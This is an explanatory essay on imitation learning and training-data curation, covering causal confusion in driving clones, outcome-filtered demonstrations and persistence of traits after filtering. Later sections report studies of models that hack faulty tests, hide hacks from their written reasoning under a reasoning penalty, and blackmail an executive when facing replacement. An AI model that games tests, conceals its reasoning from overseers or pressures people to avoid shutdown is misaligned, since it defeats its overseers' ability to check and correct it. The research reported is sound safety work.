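A car's speed can reveal its last action as easily as a second frame can. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained a network to drive in the simulator CARLA from a single camera image, the car's current speed and a command such as "turn left". Suppose the car waits at a red light for 30 seconds, recorded at ten frames a second. The rule "if the speed is zero, don't accelerate" is correct in every frame except the one in which the light has changed and the expert sets off. A learner that adopts this rule stops at the light and never leaves. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

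A car that freezes at a green light resembles the robot arms that froze because their demonstrators had paused to think. The camera could not record why those demonstrators started moving again, but here the image does show the green light, and the learner relies on the car's speed instead. If it has learned to repeat its last action, it will also tend to keep a moving car moving, so the same fault can make a car run a red light.

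The demonstrations in this study were about as clean as they could be. The expert was a program that could read the exact positions of everything in the simulator, always obeyed the traffic rules and never crashed. Codevilla and colleagues collected more than 400 hours of its driving, filtered out simulation failures, duplicates and odd cases, and kept 100 hours. They trained models on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of this data.

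In most scenarios, the model trained on 10 hours of driving performed best. As the amount of data grew, so did the share of test drives that failed because the car stood still for at least eight seconds before time ran out. Codevilla and colleagues argue that this happens because most driving consists of a few simple behaviors, so extra hours add far more examples of those than of the rare moments that call for a reaction.

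They reduced the problem by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image. This makes the network more likely to detect things that explain the speed, such as a clear road or the state of a traffic light. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

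They also trained two models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the examples. One collided with other vehicles much more often, and the other tended to stop even when there was no danger, because the demonstrations had not ruled out either driving style.

An older approach is to hide the history some of the time. *ChauffeurNet* (2018), by Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, describes an imitation-trained model that drove a real car. De Haan and colleagues explain that, during training, its developers randomly withheld inputs that might reveal past actions, so that the model could not depend on them. When De Haan and colleagues tried this, it helped on MountainCar and Hopper but on only one of the three Atari games. Wen and colleagues found that it lowered the score in five of their six tasks. They point out that the method was designed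 for a case where a single input reveals the past action, whereas in their tasks the whole previous frame revealed it.

### Why cleaner demonstrations may not help

A curator checking the data for faults would find none in these cases. The expert braked for the pedestrian and set off when the light turned green, but the learner inferred the wrong rule.

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence in *GABRIL*. They recorded people playing 15 Atari games and discarded any episode in which the player was distracted or played suboptimally. They trained plain behavioral cloning on the recordings twice, once with the ordinary screen and once with the previous action displayed on it. With the previous action displayed, the clone scored lower in all 15 games. In DemonAttack, its score fell from 734 to 263. Deleting more episodes could not have fixed this, because both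 clones were trained on the same ones.

More clean data of the same kind cannot help if the correlate and the cause always occur together in it, as with the cup and the bowl. If they occasionally occur apart, as when the brake light is still off in the first frame of braking, more data sometimes helps, and some of de Haan and colleagues' learners did catch up. But if each new hour of data has the same mix of moments as the last, the informative moments remain the same small share of the total.

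Curation can remove some of the examples that a learner would get wrong by copying its last action. A driver who creeps forward at a red light, notices and brakes again would probably fail a quality check, even though the clip shows someone braking for the light immediately after accelerating. A curator could keep the second half of the clip, or ask an expert to record a similar recovery on purpose. Codevilla and colleagues added noise to their expert's controls, which put the car in more varied positions for the expert to correct.

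### When the expert sees more than the learner

The opposite failure occurs when the real cause is missing from the learner's inputs. A human driver may slow down because of a horn that no camera records, an example that Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use to distinguish this problem from the brake light. Write s for the full situation, o for the part of it that the learner observes, and π_E for the expert's policy. The best that behavioral cloning can do is to average the expert's behavior over everything that might be going on out of view:

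π(a|o) = Σ p(s|o) π_E(a|s), summed over the situations s that look like o

Suppose an expert driver can see through parked vans, and a pedestrian is about to step out from behind one van in twenty. The expert brakes at those vans and drives past the others. All the vans look alike to the learner, so it learns that the probability of braking at a van is 5%. If it always takes the most probable action, it never brakes. If it samples, it brakes at one van in twenty, whether or not anyone is there. More data would only make its 5% estimate more precise.

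Simulated driving has this problem by design. *Learning by Cheating* (2019) trained a teacher that could read the simulator's true state, then trained a camera-based student to copy it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls this approach influential and concludes that the design of the training signal matters as much as that of the network. For years, better teachers produced better students. But *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) observes that students have since leveled off well below their teachers, and attributes this partly to information that only the teacher has.

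Researchers restricted an existing rule-based teacher for the CARLA driving simulator to roughly what the student could perceive. The new teacher ignores pedestrians and traffic lights outside the camera's view. It drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and it brakes when a visible hazard is near instead of relying on exact knowledge of everyone's speed. It also keeps to the posted limit or the usual speed of nearby vehicles, whichever is lower, because the student receives no speed limit data and sees signs only intermittently. Without such a change, a student could speed on a slow street even if its teacher never did, because the student could not tell which limit the teacher was obeying.

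The student's score on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes of about 2 km each, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 with the same network and the same amount of data. The score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. The old and new teachers both scored 73, so the gain came from demonstrations that the student could follow. On Bench2Drive, whose routes are about 150 m long, the student's score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9.

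Nguyen and colleagues found a second gap, in the directions given to teacher and student. The teacher knew the whole route, but the student received only one target point ahead. The student learned to steer straight at the target, sometimes into an obstacle. This is causal confusion again, since the path in the training data nearly always led to the target. Feeding the target into the network at an earlier stage raised the score from 34.1 to 40.7, and supplying three points instead of one raised it to 42.1. But the student then strayed from the route more often, because steering at the target had also brought it back on course.

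A version with more data, more sensors and a larger image network reached 62. But in a town missing from its training data, the improved student scored 4.0 on a distance-adjusted scale, against 58.5 for the original rule-based teacher, so closing these gaps was not enough for it to drive well in unfamiliar places. Nguyen and colleagues also leave open whether their approach works for human demonstrators. A company cannot stop human drivers from noticing things, but it could give its car more sensors, or ask paid drivers to slow down wherever the car's cameras cannot see.

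The same gap can occur when training language models. Suppose a writer answers customers' questions while looking at their account records. The answers are correct, but the records aren't in the prompts. A model trained on these answers learns to state account details confidently even when it cannot know them. The fix is to include the records in the prompts or have the writer work from the prompts alone.

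### Asking demonstrators for more than actions

When the learner's inputs contain the reason for the expert's action, developers can help the learner find it. Recent methods for doing this differ mostly in what the people collecting the data have to do.

Pfrommer and colleagues' method requires control only over how each demonstration begins. They start every run from a random state and examine the first moment, before past actions can create correlations. They keep an input feature if some part of the starting state statistically affects both that feature and the expert's next action, and hide it otherwise. At that first moment, a brake light that shows the previous action is unrelated to a randomly placed pedestrian, so the method hides the light. They prove that, under their assumptions and with enough runs, the method almost surely never hides a real cause of the expert's actions. They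 assume, among other things, that the expert is not misled by the same correlate. In practice, the method also requires a network that separates the image into distinct features.

Object masking needs no extra help from people. OREO, a 2021 method that Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested alongside their own, groups an image's pixels into objects and hides random objects during training. This keeps the learner from relying too heavily on any one object, but doesn't show it which objects matter.

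People reveal what matters by where they look. *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning* (2019) used gaze to decide which parts of the network's image features to switch off at random during training. In a driving simulator, the resulting model overtook other cars successfully 31.5% more often than one with ordinary random dropout, and it drove more than 50% farther between infractions. GABRIL instead adds a term to the loss that pushes the network's activity toward the places where the demonstrator looked. It needs an eye tracker only while people record demonstrations. In the two games where Banayeeanzade and colleagues varied the amount of gaze data, a fifth of it was enough for reasonable performance.

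In CIVIL, a demonstrator sticks small markers on the relevant objects and describes the task aloud, for instance "pick up the cup". Software then blanks out the rest of the image while the policy learns. A second network learns to extract the same features from the full image, so the robot doesn't need markers or speech after training.

| Method | What it needs | What it gained over plain cloning |
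|---|---|---|
| Random starting states (Pfrommer and colleagues) | Control over the start of each run, and separable features | Nearly matched covering the signal by hand on a pole-balancing task; fell somewhat short on a two-joint arm |
| Object masking (OREO) | No extra human input | 13.0% on average in 15 Atari games; 11.3% with the previous action on screen |
| Gaze (Banayeeanzade and colleagues) | Eye tracking during demonstrations | 13.0% and 27.1% in the same games; about 8% in simulated driving |
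| Markers and speech (Dai and colleagues) | A demonstrator who marks and names the relevant objects | Success above 77%, against about 40%, at placing a cup under a coffee machine |

The tasks differ too much to rank the methods, except for object masking and gaze, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested on the same games. The two did equally well on ordinary screens, and gaze did better when the misleading signal was present. Combining them gave 21.9% and 29.3%.

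Gaze is still a poor substitute for removing a signal the developer already knows about. In 11 of the 15 games, the gaze-trained network scored lower with the previous action on screen than plain cloning did without that action on screen.

The coffee machine result comes from a small study, but it compares the methods over equal time, with ten participants spending five minutes on each. They each recorded about eleven demonstrations when they only had to show the task, and about nine when they also used markers and speech. Dai and colleagues trained on seven minutes of data from each condition and tested nine arrangements of the table. Eight of the ten participants had worked with robots before, so complete beginners might place the markers less well.

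### Long histories and the choice of inputs

Gaze does little to solve the copycat problem. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method isn't designed for it, and a learner that attends to the right objects can still work out its last action from how those objects moved. Six years after Wen and colleagues described the problem, Park and Levine still listed extra history as a puzzle. But extra history doesn't always hurt, and in the robomimic tests a memory of recent frames helped.

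A developer therefore can't settle the question by rule and should train the policy with and without the history, then run both versions and compare how they act. The same comparison is worth making for any input that the expert's own actions could have changed, such as the car's speed or the position of a robot's gripper. A developer may be unable to remove an input that causes trouble. Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed because their model could not learn when to accelerate or brake without it. When an input has to stay, the developer can collect demonstrations in which it and the real cause predict different actions, such as a car that is already rolling when the light turns red.

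Information that the expert had and the learner lacks is easier to find. A reviewer can watch a sample of clips using only the learner's camera views, with the sound off if the learner has no microphone, and try to explain why the driver braked. If the reviewer can't, the learner's inputs don't contain the reason, and the learner needs another sensor or a different demonstration.

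## Keeping only the runs that ended well

Even with suitable demonstrators and the right inputs, a curator has to decide which recordings to keep, and the easiest way is to judge them by their results. The curator can keep the trips that ended without a crash, the robot runs that finished the task or the answers that turned out correct, often without watching a video or reading the working. But a good result can be weak evidence of good conduct, and a model trained on the kept runs copies the conduct in them.

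### The arithmetic of luck

Suppose a company records a million trips. The driver takes risks, such as following too closely, on 30% of them. Risky trips end in a crash 1% of the time, and careful trips 0.01% of the time. The company deletes every trip that ended in a crash.

| | Risky trips | Careful trips | Risky share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 300,000 | 700,000 | 30.0% |
| Crashed and deleted | 3,000 | 70 | 97.7% |
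| Kept | 297,000 | 699,930 | 29.8% |

Deleting the trips that crashed hardly changes the share of risky trips in the data, because 99% of risky trips don't end in a crash. Finishing without a crash is therefore almost no evidence of careful driving. As a filter for risky driving, the rule has a recall of 1%. It will still impress anyone who inspects the deleted trips, because nearly all of them were risky. Even if one risky trip in ten crashed, deleting the crashes would lower the risky share only to 27.8%.

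Judging drivers by their whole record works better if the same people take risks on every trip. After 100 trips each, about 37% of the risky drivers would still have a clean record, compared with 99% of the careful ones. Keeping only drivers with clean records would cut the risky share from 30% to 13.7% after 100 trips each, and to 0.3% after 500. It would be much less effective at removing people who take risks only when they are late for work.

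Selecting trips by result can also make risky behavior more common, as grading for smoothness did with speeding. If 90% of the remaining risky trips and 75% of the careful ones arrived on time, keeping only the on-time trips raises the risky share to 33.7%.

### Learning from winning bets

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) makes the same argument about methods that imitate runs according to their outcome. The best known, Decision Transformer, trains on recorded runs of mixed quality and learns to predict the next recorded action from the situation and the total score the run went on to achieve. The developer then specifies a high score, and the model takes the actions that usually preceded one in the recordings. Training a model to imitate only the high-scoring runs is a simpler version of this method.

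Their example has three actions, which the recorded players chose equally often. One is safe and always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, so its losing half must average −6. Now keep only the runs that scored exactly 1. Two-thirds of them took the safe action and one-third won the gamble. A clone of these runs gambles a third of the time, and its average score is:

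(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) = −0.17

The clone loses money even though it was trained only on winning runs. More data would not help, because the proportions among the winning runs would stay the same.

Paster and colleagues also prove when this kind of imitation works, assuming that the learner fits its data perfectly. Write s for situations, a for actions and z for the outcome the curator selects. The learner reliably achieves z if and only if selecting for z leaves the odds of what happens next unchanged:

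p(s_t | s_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1}) = p(s_t | s_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1}, z)

In the driving example, the actual probability of a crash on a risky trip is 1%, but in the kept recordings it is zero, so tailgating looks harmless. In a deterministic task, where the same actions always lead to the same result, the two probabilities match. Most benchmarks for these methods are deterministic or nearly so, which hid the problem.

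Their remedy, ESPER, scores a run by how runs like it usually turn out. A network sorts the runs into groups, and an adversarial penalty keeps the groupings from reflecting chance events. Each run then receives its group's average score, so a winning bet gets the same score as a losing one. On the gambling task, the best average score rose from −0.02 with ordinary score conditioning to 1.0, the maximum. It rose from 0.80 to 0.99 on the game Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048.

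A curator who wants to copy this idea has to keep the failures, at least for scoring, because the average for risky trips can't be computed without the crashes. The average also depends on how heavily the developer counts a crash. If an early arrival counts as 1 and a crash as only -50, a risky trip that always gains the early arrival still comes out ahead by 0.5 on average.

### Robots that succeed roughly

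A bad run can end well by chance, but it can also count as a success because the definition of success often leaves out conduct. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoDemo*, measured how much bad conduct a set of successful robot demonstrations can contain. Their demonstrator was a program that had learned the tasks by trial and error in simulation, rewarded only for completing them. In one task, a robot arm puts a banana in a bowl. In another, it inserts a peg into a hole in a board, and the run counts as a success if the peg is within 2 mm of full depth, 5 mm of center and 10 degrees of straight. A run can meet that definition even if the arm rams the board on the way.

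Park and colleagues tried two countermeasures. Shaping subtracts a penalty for unwanted contact while the demonstrator is learning. Filtering discards finished runs that break a rule, for example if the force of unwanted contact exceeds 50 newtons at any step or stays above 20 newtons for 150 milliseconds. The table covers only successful demonstrations and gives the average unwanted contact per demonstration (force multiplied by duration, in newton-seconds) and the farthest the bowl or board moved.

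| Shaping | Filtering | Banana: contact | Banana: bowl moved | Peg: contact | Peg: board moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21.3 N·s | 1.37 cm | 73.0 N·s | 10.48 cm |
| Yes | No | 15.1 N·s | 1.32 cm | 22.9 N·s | 13.13 cm |
| No | Yes | 8.1 N·s | 1.06 cm | 3.3 N·s | 2.20 cm |
| Yes | Yes | 6.8 N·s | 1.04 cm | 1.2 N·s | 5.89 cm |

In the top row, the average successful peg insertion pushed the board more than 10 cm. Without shaping, 31% of the successful banana runs and 24% of the successful peg runs passed the filter, so a curator who selected by success alone would have kept roughly two or three unacceptable runs for every acceptable one.

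The penalty alone left a good deal of contact, because completing the task could still earn more reward than the penalty took away. The penalty did not cover another fault, movement of the board on the peg task, and the board moved farther with shaping than without it, even after filtering. Shaping still raised the pass rates to 50% and 46%, so a developer would need about 6,500 successful runs to collect 3,000 acceptable peg demonstrations, compared with 12,600 without shaping.

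The filter checks contact and board movement directly, so part of its advantage in the table is guaranteed. The measurements also cover only the demonstrations, not the robot policy trained on them. Park and colleagues report how often that policy completed its tasks, but not how hard it hit things, so we don't know how much of the roughness a trained policy would have copied.

### Honest answers written under a cheating prompt

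The result a curator checks in a language model's output may be only the last few lines of a long text. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and fine-tuning on a complete rollout trains the model on both the reasoning and the answer. In 2025, three researchers used this to train a model to cheat, with training examples whose final answers were all honest.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and short programming tasks whose prompts included test cases. One test case in each task was wrong. For instance, in a task that asked for the smallest of three numbers, a test gave 10, 20 and 0 and expected 20. A program can pass such a test only by checking for that particular input and returning the wrong answer. They counted any program that did this as a hack.

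The researchers first collected answers under a prompt that encouraged cheating. They told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing the solution, and that it would not be rewarded otherwise. The model hacked 28% of the time. The researchers then drew ten answers to each problem and selected honest ones. Drawing ten kept many of the tempting problems in the data, because even if the model hacks a problem 90% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten answers is honest. The researchers used another language model to judge which answers were hacks and removed any remaining hacks, which left 146 examples.

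Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the encouraging prompt, as though the model had received only the task. For comparison, they ran standard training on the same examples with the prompt left in. They tested both models on new problems of the same kind.

Standard training lowered the hack rate, as one would expect from training on honest solutions. Training without the prompt raised it significantly above the original model's. The resulting model hacked nearly as often as one given standard training on hacks alone.

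The reasoning traces in the training data likely explain this. Half of them mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. In one example, where the task was to find the largest of three numbers, the model planned to return the first number in certain cases to comply with the faulty tests, then wrote a correct program anyway. A filter that checks only the program keeps this example. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to think about satisfying faulty tests when nobody has asked it to, which may lead to a hack on another problem.

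Developers already use this effect on purpose. They generate answers with a prompt, then train a model on those answers without the prompt, so that it behaves as if the prompt were there. The experiment used the same method but removed every answer that showed the behavior the prompt was meant to produce. The prompt still had some influence on the trained model.

The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Training without the prompt increased hacking in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked at high rates before training. In every model, though, it left more hacking than standard training did. They concluded that subliminal learning, in which a student acquires its teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait, can't fully explain the effect, though it may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect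 was strongest.

Cheating fell in the GPT-4.1 models, which also limits the finding. A model that already cheats frequently has little to learn from reasoning about cheating and a lot to learn from honest endings. A model that rarely cheats can learn more from the reasoning than from the endings, so training can make it cheat more.

### How well the experiment holds up

The most important objection from readers was that the data was not really clean, since so much of the reasoning was suspicious. The researchers replied with the counts above and published ten randomly chosen examples, of which they judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. They thereby partly conceded the objection, because the labels were perfect for the final programs, but the training data also contained reasoning that nobody had labeled.

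Another reader doubted that a language model could reliably certify 146 answers as honest. One of the researchers had checked many of them by hand, searched for words such as "test" and "incorrect", and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. The team had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, which needed no judge because the model picked between an honest program and a special-cased one. Mislabeled answers are therefore an unlikely cause. The sample is still small, though, and the researchers say they confirmed the effect only in this one coding setting.

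A third objection was to the comparison with training on pure hacks. The encouraging prompt was present during that training, so the model could learn to cheat only when told to. The reader was right that this makes "nearly as much hacking as training on hacks" sound more dramatic than it is. The comparison between the two models trained on honest answers doesn't have this problem.

Several readers asked for a test that the experiment lacks, training on the programs alone without the reasoning. If the hacking disappeared, the reasoning would be the cause, but if some remained, the programs themselves would be passing on the trait. The researchers agreed that the test would be valuable. One of them also predicted that selecting answers whose reasoning did not mention tests would shrink the effect by about 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models, if it halved the mentions of tests.

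The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat. Their result is still a warning for anyone who generates training answers under one prompt and trains on them under another. Developers can also reverse the change of prompt to reduce a behavior.

### Masking the mistakes inside a successful run

A curator can keep a successful run but leave its bad parts out of training. Zhang, Deng and colleagues did this in *ROSS* (2026), using runs left over from earlier training of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight language model. They started with runs whose final result had passed an automatic check. A second language model, GLM-5.2, then read each run and marked the passages worth imitating or, in long software tasks, the errors to leave out.

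The loss is the familiar one, with the weight now attached to each piece of text instead of each run:

L = −Σ m_t log π(z_t | z_1, …, z_{t−1}) / Σ m_t, where m_t is 0 or 1

Here z_t is the next word or piece of a word. A masked passage has m = 0, so the model doesn't learn to produce it, but the passage stays in the context for later words. In one run, the model counted 1,024 solutions to a math problem, checked for a missed constraint and corrected the count to 1,007. Masking the wrong count trains the model to correct the mistake without training it to make the mistake. Deleting the wrong count would also remove the context that made the correction necessary.

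Over the first 100 steps of the earlier training, masked text made up 10% of successful math runs and 26% of successful coding runs. As the model improved, the share fell from 11.6% to 9.3% in math but rose from 22.7% to 28.1% in coding. Most of the masked math runs contained mistakes that the model later corrected, and most of the masked coding runs contained needless exploration.

The table compares average benchmark scores before and after retraining. The math and coding columns come from models already specialized in those subjects. The mixed column comes from a model trained on math, coding and instruction following together, and the last column comes from a model that fixes bugs in real software.

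| Retrained on | Math | Coding | Mixed | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 75.2 | 42.1 | 58.4 | 64.2 |
| All successful runs | 76.0 | 40.8 | 57.7 | 65.2 |
| Approved runs, all text | 76.3 | 43.0 | 58.5 | – |
| Approved runs, faults masked | 77.0 | 44.2 | 62.2 | 68.4 |

Training on every successful run made the coding model and the mixed model worse. Dropping the runs that the reviewer could not approve, including 22% of the math runs and 5% of the coding runs, reversed the damage. The last two rows use the same runs and differ only in masking, which made a difference of less than a point in math and 3.7 points in the mixed model. The mixed model gained most on instruction following, even though the method masks nothing there, so imitating messy math and code may have done some general harm.

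Masked text can also be useful. After the math training, the model retrained on all successful runs beat the one trained with masking by 0.4 to 2.2 points on both coding benchmarks and on instruction following.

These scores measure ability, but a curator who wants to exclude a behavior needs to know whether it became rarer. Zhang and colleagues report one case in which a smaller model had picked up a habit of repeating its final answer, once writing "106" until it ran out of space. Retraining with masks cut the share of responses with at least five marked answers from 84.5% to 21.5% and raised the math score from 52.1 to 63.7. They did not retrain this model on the same runs without masks, so the improvement can't be credited to masking in particular. Text that suggested repetition or cheating was the main masked content in fewer than 2% of the sampled coding runs and in none of the math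 runs, so the experiment barely tests whether masking reduces cheating.

### Penalizing the reasoning

A developer who has seen how reasoning about cheating can spread might decide to punish that reasoning directly. In a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when a small training run, not part of any production model, put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run used reinforcement learning, where the model is scored on its own attempts, rather than imitation.

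Over the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those solution features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the scoring did not include the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

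Deleting saved rollouts can have a similar effect on the next model, though it puts no such pressure on the model that wrote them. Suppose a curator can't reliably recognize a hack from the program and instead drops every rollout whose reasoning mentions one. At the rates from the start of Google's run, this removes 89 of every 100 hacks and keeps the 11 whose reasoning doesn't mention them. Every hack left in the training data is then an example of cheating without saying so. To catch these, the curator also needs a separate check on the programs, such as hidden tests with correct answers.

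## Deleting a behavior from fine-tuning data

Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that deleting every answer that visibly shows an unwanted behavior from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data often does little to remove the behavior from the trained model. It ran a series of experiments on hereditary traits to find out why. These traits are quirks of a teacher model that reappear in students trained on its rollouts (complete answers, including any written reasoning). A researcher working independently then repeated much of the study with openly available models.

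These are the most direct tests of deletion so far. Both are informal reports, and both used other language models, called autoraters, to score the behavior.

### Three traits of Gemini

Google DeepMind picked three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after SFT but Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, does not.

To measure negative emotion, the team repeatedly told the model that its answers were wrong, and an autorater scored the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. To measure doubt about the date, they used 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026 and counted the rollouts that questioned whether it was really 2026, even if only in the model's reasoning.

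The third trait is blackmail in a modified version of a scenario from the AI company Anthropic. The model handles email at a fictional company, learns that it is about to be replaced, and discovers that the executive responsible is having an affair. The score is the share of rollouts in which the model threatens to reveal the affair. Google DeepMind calls the scenario highly contrived, so the score is useful for comparing models but doesn't estimate how often a deployed model would blackmail anyone.

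The student models in these experiments went through SFT but none of the later stages of training. Google DeepMind had already found that those later stages contribute little to Gemini's safety-relevant properties.

### Seven possible explanations

Google DeepMind considered seven reasons why a trait might survive filtering:

- The filter misses very mild examples of the trait, and the student generalizes from them to stronger ones.
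- The trait passes through subliminal learning, in data that need have no visible connection to it.
- The model learned during pretraining what Gemini is like. Some SFT answers then teach it that it is Gemini, and it adopts the rest of that character.
- The remaining answers, taken together, suggest an assistant that would also have the trait.
- The SFT prompts don't settle how to behave in the situation where the trait appears, so the model falls back on its pretraining prior.
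- Certain prompts distort the model even if the answers to them are perfect, as might happen if every prompt were a trick question.
- Pretraining fixed the trait so firmly that no SFT data could remove it.

The two explanations about character come from the persona selection model, which treats training as a search for an assistant character that fits all the data.

Each explanation has a different remedy. A more sensitive filter would help if the original filter had missed mild examples, but not if the prompts never covered the situation. If pretraining had made the trait permanent, the developer would have to start from another model.

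### Same prompts, different teachers

Gemini and Olmo differ in their pretraining, their SFT prompts and their SFT answers, so comparing the finished models can't show which of these causes a trait. Google DeepMind therefore changed one thing at a time. The team took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and trained pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, each time with answers from a different source. One set was the original Olmo answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. The team generated the other sets with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

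The student doubted the date and blackmailed when it was trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but did neither when it was trained on the Olmo answers to the same prompts. Students trained on Kimi's or GLM's answers also did neither, so the result isn't specific to the Olmo data.

This is good evidence that pretraining had not fixed these two traits, because the same pretrained model lost them when the answers changed. It also counts against both explanations based on the prompts, since the traits appeared with one teacher's answers and not with the others', although the prompts were identical.

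Google DeepMind also considers subliminal learning less likely, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had different initial weights, and the effect is best established for models that share them. The students also did not simply reproduce their teachers' behavior, since they generally doubted the date less often than their teachers and blackmailed more often.

The three traits responded differently to the changes, so it is unlikely that the model acquired all of them at once by recognizing itself as Gemini. This is evidence against only the simplest version of that explanation, because a character could have several parts that training strengthens separately.

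Two explanations remain plausible for why blackmail and doubt about the date persist after filtering. The filter may miss mild examples, and the answers as a whole may imply a character who would behave in these ways.

### Dropping the prompts and replacing the answers

To narrow down which answers mattered, the team mixed Gemini's answers with the Olmo answers. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. The team tried using one source's answers for those prompts and the other source's for the rest, and also tried dropping those 734 prompts. They did the same with 540 prompts where at least one answer involved roleplay, this time measuring blackmail.

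As described earlier, replacing Gemini's answers to the date prompts removed the student's doubt about the date, but dropping the prompts did not. A student trained on Gemini's answers to only the 734 date prompts, and Olmo's answers to all the others, doubted the date. The 540 roleplay prompts had the same effects on blackmail.

So Gemini's answers to the date prompts were enough to produce the doubt. Its answers to the other 9,266 prompts were also enough, provided the training data contained no different answers to the date prompts. The crude vote model from the stop-sign example reproduces this pattern. Suppose each date prompt counts as one vote on how to treat dates, each other prompt counts as a hundredth of a vote, and the student's doubt depends on Gemini's share of the votes. The vote shares below are calculated from these invented weights, and the last column gives Google DeepMind's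 results.

| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 | Gemini's share of the votes | Did the student doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | 100% | Yes |
| Dropped | Gemini | 100% | Yes, about as much |
| Olmo data | Gemini | 11% | No |
| Gemini | Olmo data | 89% | Yes |
| Olmo data | Olmo data | 0% | No |

Dropping the date prompts removes 734 votes for Gemini but adds none for any other model, so the remaining votes, about 93, are all for Gemini. Replacing the answers instead gives Olmo 734 votes, far more than Gemini's 93.

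The model also fits another of the team's experiments, in which they chose at random which prompts got Gemini's answers. Date doubt rose smoothly with the number of Gemini answers. Blackmail fits less well, since it appeared with fewer Gemini answers, and the results were noisier.

Almost every other subset the team tried also affected blackmail, including 210 prompts that one of the sources refused and 2,327 where an answer mentioned that the situation might be a simulation. None of these subsets affected date doubt more than its size would predict. A developer who stopped after finding the roleplay prompts would have missed other causes of the blackmail.

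The Olmo answers may have made the Gemini student less able to notice the opportunity for blackmail, but that explains little of the difference between it and the other students. It noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than they did, and when it noticed, it was the least likely of them to act on it. Olmo itself hardly ever notices the opportunity, which is probably why it doesn't blackmail.

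### Why negative emotion was different

The negative emotion score fell when the team replaced Gemini's own SFT prompts with Olmo's. After that, changing the teacher that wrote the answers made little difference.

This points to something specific to Gemini's SFT data. Its prompts may leave unclear how the model should react to repeated criticism. They may also include frustrating tasks on which the teacher began to sound upset in its answers, and the Olmo prompts never elicit such answers. Google DeepMind did not try to distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true.

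Pretraining seems to contribute as well. After training on the Olmo data, Olmo's pretrained model scored significantly lower than Gemini's. Prompts and pretraining are therefore still plausible explanations for this trait, even though the other two results weakened both explanations. Deleting examples of negative emotion from Gemini's own SFT data had also failed, though possibly for a different reason.

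### The replication: distress

The independent replication used teachers and students from different model families, which makes subliminal learning a less likely explanation. It drew 20,000 prompts from the same distribution as Olmo's SFT data. In the first experiment, generating the answers cost about $3 and training a student on them cost about $30, not counting the filtering.

In that experiment, the researcher fine-tuned a pretrained Qwen model with 9 billion parameters on rollouts from Gemma 3 27B, a Google model prone to expressing distress when told it is wrong. An autorater scored the most negative passage in each of the Qwen model's replies from 0 to 10. Before training, the researcher had used an autorater to delete the 1,011 of 20,000 rollouts that scored 1 or more.

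The student still averaged 0.68, far below its teacher's score, and most of its nonzero scores were 1s and 2s. But a student trained on answers from Llama 3.1 70B scored lower, so fine-tuning on just any teacher's answers doesn't explain the result. Longer replies don't explain it either, because the difference between the two students remained after the researcher adjusted for length.

To make the filter stricter, the researcher ran the autorater three times with different random settings and deleted every rollout that any pass flagged. This nearly doubled the number of deleted rollouts, to 1,988, but lowered the average only to 0.63. The ranges across repeated training runs overlapped, so even that small improvement may be noise. Of the 977 extra rollouts, 93% scored 2 or lower in every pass, so the stricter filter mostly removed borderline cases.

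The researcher also tested whether the student showed distress because it had inferred that it was Gemma. Deleting every answer that mentioned Gemma, Google, DeepMind or a few related names stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma, but it still showed just as much distress. This is better evidence against the explanation based on a known character than the comparison of Gemini's three traits, because the researcher checked that the student's stated identity had changed.

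### The replication: blackmail and censorship

Gemma 4 31B blackmailed nearly every time in a version of the scenario where its assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans. The student, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had already been through chat training and blackmailed in 7 of 150 rollouts (5%). After training on Gemma's answers, it blackmailed in 116 of 450 rollouts (26%), pooled over three training runs with rates from 21% to 31%.

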